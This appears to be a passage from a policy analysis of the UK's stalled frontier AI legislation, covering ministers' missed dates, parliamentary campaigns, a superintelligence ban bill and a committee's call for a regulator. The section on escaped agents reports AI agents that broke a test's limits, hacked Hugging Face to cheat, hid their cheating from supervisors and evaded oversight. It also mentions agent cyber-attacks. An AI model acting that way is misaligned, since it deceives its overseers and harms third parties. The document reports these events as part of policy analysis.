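Neither minister explained how the law would identify future systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggested one possible design. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or models within a factor of ten of the largest at any given time. Developers would have to keep risks tolerable, protect their models from theft, and give information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models. The study also called for a regulator with enforcement powers, which would have gone further than Kyle's plan for an independent institute.

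### A record of missed dates

The table shows the main promises and reported plans up to February 2026.

| Date | Who | Promise or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | The government, in the King's Speech | To "seek to establish" legislation | It introduced no frontier AI bill |
| 6 November 2024 | Kyle | A law in the next year | The year passed without a bill |
| 21 November 2024 | Vallance | An "extensive consultation" as part of the bill | DSIT later set a date of spring 2025 |
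| 13 January 2025 | DSIT | To consult on a law and make AISI statutory, by spring 2025 | It did neither by that date |
| 3 February 2025 | Ministers, in a written statement | "Highly targeted legislation" | The Guardian reported a postponement later that month |
| June 2025 | Kyle, according to the Guardian | A wider bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament | Kyle left the post in September |
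| By February 2026 | Kendall | Legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation | The AI minister had not seen a general study of the gaps |

Even the first deadline was uncertain. The Financial Times reported that Kyle would present the bill in the current parliament, which could last until 2029, while Tech Monitor reported that he would present it in the current session, which ended in 2026. Both reported that he had also said Britain would legislate in the next year.

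Starmer sounded less committed to legislation than his technology secretary. In January 2025, while DSIT was promising to consult on a bill, he introduced the action plan by saying Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues quote this as a sign that he would remain cautious about legislation. The remark made the law sound much less urgent, though it did not contradict Kyle's plan, since ministers could argue that AISI had already been testing models for more than a year.

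In February the Guardian reported that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, but that its Labour sources now expected nothing before the summer. Kyle had promised to keep the bill narrow, but in June the Guardian reported that he wanted a "comprehensive" one covering safety as well as copyright, one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, and that this bill would have to wait for the next session. *Fake bridge, real consequences*, a commentary from the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, also said that the wider bill might not arrive before mid-2026.

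PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reminded Kyle's colleagues that he had once proposed making frontier labs release their safety data. Kendall had replaced him on 5 September 2025, so by then it was up to her to carry out that promise.

Kendall told the science committee that she would bring in appropriate legislation to address any gaps in AI regulation, as its chair, Onwurah, recalled at a hearing in February 2026. Kyle had said that powerful models needed a law because of what they could do, but Kendall promised to legislate only if someone first found existing law inadequate.

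Onwurah asked whether anyone had analysed the gaps, as her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had not seen a single study of the gaps across AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own reviews. He explained that ministers instead looked for particular harms and acted on those.

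One of his examples was the Online Safety Act, which requires internet platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content. It did not cover some chatbots, so ministers had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them under it. His other example was that ministers had decided to make clear that developers could be criminally liable if their models could produce images of child sexual abuse. Labour was therefore willing to legislate on AI, including on what developers built, when it could point to a specific and widely recognised harm. Legislating this way is unlikely to produce a law against loss of control, because it relies on evidence of harm that people have already experienced.

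Starmer's government had another chance to set out its plans in the King's Speech that opened the 2026 session, but it had still introduced no frontier AI bill when he left office in July.

### The lapsed plan for compulsory testing

In September 2026, as AISI's access to American models became uncertain, the Guardian reported that ministers under Starmer had explored compulsory pre-release testing. The work had lapsed in his last months in office. Compulsory testing would have gone beyond the code that Kyle described to MPs in 2024 and replaced the voluntary testing that Vallance had defended.

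Narayan had shown no enthusiasm for such a change at the February hearing. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan's main example was the law on automated decisions, which sets conditions that organisations must meet before using software to make certain decisions about people. Most other regulators checked for breaches after release. Chakrabarti observed that medicines need approval before sale. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and called AISI's early testing combined with later enforcement "an appropriate starting position".

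Onwurah then raised AISI's December 2025 report, in which testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, and asked whether ministers still planned to make the institute statutory. Narayan said the institute's access to models before release was unmatched in the world, and that he had seen no reason to change its design to improve that access. He promised only to keep the question under review.

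This is consistent with the Guardian's report, because officials often study options that ministers have not adopted, and "explored" could describe anything from a few meetings to a draft law. But Narayan's argument for leaving AISI alone depended on companies continuing to give it access, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about six months later. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in the law.

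### Why the bill stalled

The bill was in difficulty before most of the events usually cited to explain why it was not introduced. Ministers had not committed to a bill in July 2024, and by the end of the year Kyle and Vallance were giving different impressions of whether testing would be compulsory, which is good evidence that the policy was unsettled. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while the government was drafting the bill, warned that getting it right would be complex.

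The Guardian's sources said the bill was postponed in February 2025 partly because of relations with the Trump administration, and the timing supports them. Ministers were still promising targeted legislation on 3 February, but within two weeks Vance had attacked precautionary regulation in Paris, Britain had refused to sign the summit declaration, and Kyle had taken the word "safety" out of AISI's name. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, who became an assistant to Trump, as saying that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive" in some very conservative circles. A bill associated with that term could have been awkward for a government seeking good relations with Trump.

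Still, the direct claim that Trump's return delayed the bill comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. The public record shows only that ministers changed their language and diplomacy at about the same time. At the February 2026 hearing, Lord Rook raised rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its cooperation with other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally, but said he had also met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway. Nobody asked him whether the deal had affected the bill.

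There is more public evidence that ministers feared deterring investment, although it is also indirect. Kyle said that technology companies were outspending "our entire British state" on innovation, and that the government should approach them with humility and the statecraft it used with other countries. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, after finding the regulator's plans to promote growth insufficient. Ritchie and colleagues, who are outside researchers, suggest that fear of losing overseas investment, particularly from America, is "one possible reason" for inaction on the bill.

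The economic argument against the bill is that Britain is a small market, so a company facing new requirements there might leave, whereas it would be more reluctant to abandon the much larger EU market. But this is a weak objection to the bill Kyle described, since he said he would not ask companies to do more than they had already promised. To leave over such a bill, a company would have had to object to being legally bound by its own promises, or fear that Parliament would add to them later. Ministers also made the opposite case in public. Vallance told peers that companies lacked certainty and could not progress without it, and DSIT said legislation would help growth.

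Copyright can explain only the later delay. Ministers still had no preferred copyright policy in March 2026, so a safety law that had to wait for one could not have moved before then. The copyright delay is on the public record, but the main source for the decision to combine AI safety and copyright is the Guardian's account of Kyle's intentions. If that account is right, Kyle tied a fairly narrow proposal to a dispute his government had no prospect of resolving soon.

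Narayan openly made the argument from technical change, telling the February hearing that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. Ritchie and colleagues gave a more concrete version in July 2025. They expected models to improve at least as much before Britain could pass a bill as they had between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its later o3 model. They also noted that newer models gained ability by using more computing power when answering questions, so a threshold based only on computing power used in training could miss some of the most capable ones.

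These are good reasons to let a regulator update thresholds, as the study recommended, but poor reasons for having no law. In December 2024, Kyle had used the technology's growing power as his main argument for legislating. His proposed law would also have been easier than most to keep up to date, because companies were already supposed to maintain their own safety frameworks.

The effect of ministerial turnover on the bill is unclear. Kyle was still in office when the spring 2025 consultation failed to appear and when the Guardian reported both postponements, so his departure cannot have caused them. It may have made the bill harder to revive, since his successors had not made his promises. When Onwurah asked Narayan why AISI had changed its name, he said the decision "preceded me" and that his information was second-hand. Turnover is a more plausible explanation for the end of the compulsory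 testing work, which lapsed as Starmer's government was ending. A prime minister about to lose his job would have found it difficult to start a dispute with American developers.

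## Cross-party pressure in Parliament for binding rules, 2023 to summer 2026

MPs and peers began asking for an AI law before Labour promised one. From 2023 to the summer of 2026 they pressed for it through committee reports, a private member's bill, a campaign statement and a series of short debates, none of which could force ministers to act. Some wanted a law covering every organisation that uses AI, others wanted one for the few companies building frontier models, and by early 2026 several wanted an international ban on superintelligence.

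### The science committee's two reports

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *The governance of artificial intelligence* on 31 August 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. The report recommended "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech. The committee had a Conservative chair, Greg Clark, and a Conservative majority, so some of the pressure on Sunak came from his own party.

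The members' main argument was about influence. They said the EU and the United States were setting standards that could become the default everywhere, even if Britain could design better ones. They also listed twelve problems for regulators, the first being bias and the last an "existential challenge". On that challenge, they said only that if AI might threaten human life, regulation would have to protect national security.

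Sunak argued against an early law in October 2023, and by May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was asking for less than it had before. In its last report before the election, which it summarised in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee accepted that existing regulators should lead. It asked the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers.

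Its members were worried by suggestions that AISI had been unable to examine some frontier models before release. They wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons, which ministers could have done without a new law.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* in November 2023. The table summarises its nine clauses, based on UK Parliament's text of the bill.

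| Clause | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps in their responsibilities, monitor risks and accredit auditors |
| 2 | Make the authority take account of the white paper's five principles, and of others on testing, inclusive design and proportionate burdens |
| 3 | Set up "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on real customers under supervision |
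| 4 | Make any business that develops, deploys or uses AI appoint an officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use |
| 5 | Make developers report the data and creative work they train on and confirm they have consent; require labels on AI products and services; open businesses to independent audit |
| 6 | Make the authority consult the public and involve it over the long term |
| 7 | Define AI, in broad terms |
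| 8 | Let ministers create offences and fines through regulations |
| 9 | Apply the law throughout the United Kingdom |

Labour later promised rules for a handful of companies, whereas the duties in clauses 4 and 5 of Holmes's bill could have reached a shop with a chatbot on its website. His examples in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) were people whom software turns down for a job, a loan or a liver transplant. No clause singled out frontier models or gave AISI a right to test them. The bill was also less binding than it looked, because ministers would still have had to write most of the duties in later regulations and could have abolished the authority in the same way.

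At second reading in March 2024 Viscount Camrose, Sunak's AI minister, opposed the bill's main clauses. He said a team inside DSIT could do the authority's work for now, AI officers would be a disproportionate burden for most uses of AI, and nobody had shown that labelling worked on a large scale. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative supporter of the bill, thought the search for regulatory gaps should be kept even if the rest of the bill was dropped. Two years later Narayan had still not seen a regulatory gap.

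Labour's front bench welcomed the bill's principles without endorsing every clause. At third reading on 10 May, Lord Leong said a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation", according to Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024). The Lords passed the bill that day and sent it to the Commons, where it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* linked the timing to the government putting regulation "on the back burner" the week before. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* shows no progress beyond first reading (the formal introduction). The bill lapsed when the session ended in 2026.

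### ControlAI's briefings and its statement

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, ran a separate campaign that concentrated on the most powerful models. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its staff had no connections in Parliament when they began contacting MPs and peers in late 2024, offering to brief them on the risk of extinction. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 45-minute meetings, after which about one politician in three supported the campaign's statement.

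*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the success rate later rose to almost half, and credits about three staff with more than 160 meetings. Its co-authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They acknowledge the conflict of interest, and their figures come largely from the campaign.

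The statement, printed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has three short paragraphs:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligence would compromise national and global security.
- Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

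A signature therefore commits a politician to fairly little. The signatory accepts that superintelligence would threaten security and asks for something Labour had already promised. The sentence about extinction reports other people's opinion. The statement names no bill, regulator or test, and does not call for a ban. ControlAI's staff raised a ban separately, and the group's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) says they moved on to the case for one as politicians came to understand the subject. Some signatories now support a ban, but the number of signatures does not show how many.

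The list grew fastest in its first year. It had passed 100 names by December 2025, when CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025) reported support from members of all four UK legislatures. According to lgonza, it had 125 names by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. At the end of July, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) still put the total at "more than 125".

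ControlAI does not state its supporters' parties, so the table counts the 44 MPs on its published list in May 2026 by the party each was elected for.

| Party | MPs who had signed | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 |

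Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 had signed. More than half the signatories were Labour, but they made up only 6% of the party's MPs. Support was therefore cross-party but thin in the parties with the most MPs. Only one Liberal Democrat had signed, although the party had proposed AI regulation in its manifesto, so a missing name does not necessarily indicate opposition. MPs who are not on the list may have refused to sign or may never have had a briefing.

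The same list includes 44 members of the Lords. Conservatives are the largest group among them, with 17, nearly six times as many as in the Commons. Peers do not face re-election and have less to lose by breaking with their party, which may explain some of the difference.

### The winter debates

ControlAI's supporters were prominent in parliamentary debates and questions on advanced AI that winter. The first debate, on 10 December 2025, took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened it with help from another campaign group, PauseAI. He asked for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI.

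Mohamed had defined the subject of the debate as AI that could directly harm or kill people, but within 90 minutes MPs had also discussed sexual deepfakes, novelists' copyright and homework (Hansard, 2025). Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister who had signed ControlAI's statement, made one of the most specific requests, for a bill requiring developers to have frontier models evaluated before release. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru called for a global prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely.

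Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, opposed regulating the technology itself, which he compared to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Narayan similarly replied that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. He promised to tell Parliament about the timing of "any consultation" before legislation, although DSIT had given a date for one eleven months earlier.

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, raised the subject in the Lords. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of future AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support and asked ministers to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement against it. Most speakers shared his alarm, but Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a great deal of hype about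 human-level AI. She worried more about public services depending on systems that a power cut could disable.

Lord Leong, who had promised urgent regulation while in opposition 20 months earlier, answered for the government. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether regulating AI at the point of use gave the developers of general-purpose models "a free pass". Leong replied that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate. He added that he personally thought it would be "very difficult" to cover everything in one AI bill (Hansard, 2026). That was a reasonable objection to a law as broad as Holmes's, but Labour's pledge was much narrower.

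### Lord Hunt's case for a moratorium

On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. He argued that companies were racing because each felt compelled to keep up with the others, so no company could be expected to stop alone. He said countries shared an interest in stopping, since even rival military powers would suffer if they lost control of their own weapons or infrastructure. He pointed out that governments had agreed nuclear reductions during the Cold War and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the previous week that he would support a pause if everyone else joined.

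Hunt also borrowed an argument from Baroness Harding, a Conservative. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive in the lab for only about two days, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research. Britain had therefore settled a moral question before advances in technology made it necessary, and other countries followed. Harding herself wanted a similar commission on AI, which was more modest than a moratorium.

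The main objections to a moratorium were practical. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, called it unenforceable and asked ministers to consult on giving AISI legal powers. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that a country could hide an AI project more easily than a nuclear weapons programme, and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would continue developing AI while the West held back.

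Markham was attacking a one-sided pause, which Hunt had not proposed, but hidden projects would also be a problem under a treaty, which would depend on what inspectors could detect. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, had argued three weeks earlier that the most advanced systems needed scarce chips and huge data centres, which governments could monitor. As long as that remains true, a terrorist group is unlikely to build a frontier model unnoticed. A secret state project is harder to rule out, and monitoring would become more difficult if developers learned to build such systems with much less computing power.

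Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not take up the proposal. She said that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all" (Hansard, 2026). Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported her reply as a dismissal. Her reasoning was nearly the opposite of Hunt's, because he thought the danger came from everyone trying to lead.

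On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and prominent supporter of ControlAI, raised superintelligence at question time in the Lords. She asked when ministers would regulate, and called for independent testing before and after release. Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary", and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said most experts expected this in the 2040s, if at all. Viscount Colville, an independent peer, asked about copying a Californian law that requires developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong's reply was about skills training and small businesses (Hansard, 2026).

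### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was meanwhile investigating whether existing law protected people's rights against AI. Its chair, Lord Alton, and one of its Conservative members, Sir Desmond Swayne, are on ControlAI's list of supporters. On 17 December 2025 the committee questioned witnesses who disagreed about superintelligence: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school.

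Yampolskiy and Mollick both said technology companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Swayne, who had just received the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy answered eleven. Mollick answered four or five, but told the committee to listen also to people whose answer was eleven, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

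Yampolskiy wanted bans and monitoring like those for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while Mollick wanted officials who could spot new harms and respond quickly, because nobody could predict them all. OpenAI's staff, he said, had not foreseen that ChatGPT would disrupt education. His method suits harms that people can correct after they appear. It would work for loss of control only if smaller failures came first and governments acted on them. The government policy that Narayan described to the same committee two months later was closer to Mollick's approach.

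### What the signatures are worth

The simplest objection to ControlAI's campaign is that politicians risk almost nothing by signing a statement. lgonza replies that publicly backing a statement about extinction was a lot to ask, because few politicians had discussed the subject before. The assessment compares the campaign with eight others and finds that it recruited unusually quickly for its size, but speed is a poor measure of influence. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and the law passed within four years. That campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

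The signatories' later actions are better evidence. Fairfax, Hunt and Berger all raised the subject in the Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored the amendment. Most of the other signatories did not speak in any of that winter's debates.

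Few frontbenchers have signed, and the campaign has mostly approached backbenchers. Ministers in any case cannot publicly demand a law that the government has not adopted. Exceptions in opposition include Clement-Jones and Camrose, who both spoke for their parties in the January debate. Camrose had resisted Holmes's bill as a minister. According to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, he has since argued for explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks, with requirements for off-switches and independent oversight. His case suggests that politicians find it easier to support binding rules when they are out of office, although their support is less useful then.

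The campaign is also professionally organised, and its supporters are open about this. Several peers thanked ControlAI during the debates. Their speeches share some material, such as a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people may understand only 3% of how AI systems work. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the campaign's backers.

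Campaigners reply that the companies lobby far more. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is uneven, as noted in the assessment, because ControlAI mainly seeks out backbenchers and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. It does show that both sides lobbied. The objection about lobbying is stronger against treating 125 signatures as a sign of public demand, since most of them came from private briefings.

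### The debate of June 2026

The King's Speech in May 2026 again contained no AI regulation bill. On 4 June Holmes asked the government in the Lords for its view of the case for an AI law covering every sector. He said young people were losing jobs to automated screening without knowing it, and that clear rules would help businesses as well as the public.

Two Labour peers pressed their own government. Baroness Alexander asked when it would launch its consultation and whether it would make testing compulsory for high-risk AI. Lord Watson, a supporter of ControlAI, asked why ministers had dropped binding rules for the most powerful models. Tarassenko warned that a future government could close AISI overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, but did not win a place in the ballot.

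Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed a new regulator. He thought compliance costs would favour large companies over new ones, and said Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos showed that developers had a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Three months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. This was narrower than Holmes's bill but more than the government was offering.

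Lloyd instead promoted a planned bill on regulating for growth, which would let businesses test new products under supervision. Harper asked why the government had changed its approach. Lloyd replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors (Hansard, 2026). Both points were already true in 2024, when Labour promised a law on AI developers, so neither explains the change.

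## Two proposals for a law in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had tried to amend the cybersecurity bill in March, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, proposed an AI Safety Bill and a regulator separate from AISI with the power to pause or ban models. Both proposals went further than the law Kyle had described to MPs in 2024.

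### Escaped agents and a resignation

Part of the pressure for a law came from a failure at OpenAI. In July its agents got round a test's limits by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use, then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were more than a thousand agents and that they were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions.

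On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had written Labour's action plan, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

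Reports also emerged that month that agents built by American developers had carried out cyber-attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought AI companies were failing to "act responsibly". He believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Financial Times also revealed that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

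The attacks were good evidence that developers could not reliably contain their own agents, and that governments needed to know quickly when containment failed. They were weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were cheating on a task their developer had set, which is very different from overpowering a state.

### What Sobel's bill would ban

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. ControlAI had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement.

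The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. The government would also be legally required to seek a worldwide ban.

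Unlike the usual definition, this one concerns what a system could do to the authorities, not how well it thinks. A system that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to them. A less intelligent system that was exceptionally good at breaking into government networks might be illegal, even if it did only what its owners wanted.

Few people would defend a right to build what the bill describes, but the bill would be difficult to apply. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and nobody can safely run a full test of whether it could defeat a government. If the authorities waited for proof that it could, they might no longer be able to enforce the law.

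ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would cover the "precursors" to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. It would create monitoring and control powers, including a power to prohibit. The bill's reach would depend heavily on what counted as a precursor. If the term covered only systems on the verge of superintelligence, officials might still intervene too late, but a broad definition could include models that businesses already use.

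Sobel told MPs that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He presented the ban as a defence of national sovereignty, which gave politicians who dislike regulation a reason to support it.

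### The letter to Burnham and the second reading

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Fifteen were former ministers. The others included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

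The letter's signatories asked the prime minister to back a particular bill, whereas those who signed ControlAI's earlier campaign statement asked only for binding regulation. The letter is therefore better evidence of support for a ban.

They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to build "a coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would achieve little without the United States and China. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on Sobel's bill alongside one that Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, was preparing. Pinsent Masons thought Sanders's bill unlikely to make progress in a Republican-majority Congress.

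The government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. It had not become law by December, and had almost no chance without ministers' support. Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake planned to use another Commons debate, on 26 October, to press for an international agreement and restrictions on superintelligence (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

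### The committee's case for a regulator

Byrne's committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It began hearing evidence on AI safety on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials.

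The members published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Like Labour ministers before them, they argued that Britain would not get the full economic benefit of AI unless people trusted it. The summer's incidents gave this argument more force than it had in 2025. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the top of a wide range, and it estimates the effect of AI rather than the effect of a safety law.

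The committee criticised the voluntary approach more directly. It praised AISI but pointed out that companies' cooperation did not guarantee pre-release access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

The members thought no single measure would be enough and recommended five kinds of action together:

- targeted rules for known risks;
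- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company or public body infringes;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

The general duty could cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. But developers could not easily tell in advance how much they had to do, so they would also need more specific rules. Those rules would give the proposed regulator something definite to enforce.

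A good reason to keep that regulator separate from AISI is that companies might be less open with an institute that could also punish them. AISI's scientists have learned a lot from companies that chose to work with them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that AISI was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Separation would not remove the problem entirely, because a regulator would probably rely on AISI's findings when deciding whether to ban a model.

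OpenAI has reportedly asked for British legislation too. That weakens the argument that any law would drive developers away, though a company can want a law without wanting a regulator that could ban its products. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, so a duty to submit models for testing would have changed little for it and could have forced less willing competitors to do the same.

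### An untested American model under each proposal

In autumn 2026, British law did not require an American company to submit a powerful new model to AISI for testing before releasing it to British customers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that some laws for particular sectors, such as those on medical devices, and very general emergency legislation might apply, but that there was "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

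The ban in Sobel's bill depends on what a model can do. Even if the company had skipped the test, prosecutors would still have to show that a model AISI had never examined met the definition of superintelligence. If they succeeded, the criminal courts could punish the company for deploying it in Britain. If the model fell short of the definition but counted as a precursor, the government could use the bill's monitoring and control powers. A frontier model that was neither could stay on sale.

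The committee's proposals would address the missing test itself. A regulator could pause or ban the model without having to prove that it threatened the state. The table lists the ten gaps the committee found in British law and how closing each one could affect this company.

| Gap | What closing it could mean for the company |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms and risks that are acceptable | The regulator would have a standard for judging the model |
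| No statutory power to access models | The company could not lawfully refuse to let experts examine it |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders would check the company's own test results |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | The company would have duties while building the model and using it in-house |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | The company would have to make its safety case before launch |
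| No mandatory incident reporting | It would have to disclose a serious failure, such as agents escaping from a test |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The regulator could order it to suspend or withdraw the model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | It would face stricter checks before letting people download the model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | People harmed by the model would have a clearer route to compensation |
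| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee could more safely reveal why the company had avoided testing |

The first gap may be the hardest to close. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without an agreed limit, a regulator could demand evidence from the company but would struggle to justify a ban. The committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable.

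A British regulator would also have difficulty supervising the company's training or internal use of the model in California. The company might withdraw from Britain, leaving AISI without the model and British businesses without the product. Britain would still be exposed if the model helped criminals elsewhere attack British networks.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so if a company published one abroad, people in Britain could obtain copies that no regulator could reliably recall. For this reason, the committee was particularly concerned about cheap open-weight models from China. A British rule on irreversible release could restrain a developer in Britain, but restraining one in Hangzhou would probably require an international agreement.

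*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government sought powers of its own in October, when it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems. If Parliament agreed, ministers could demand access to the American model. That would address the committee's second gap for at least some models, but the clause would still be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or business in Britain.

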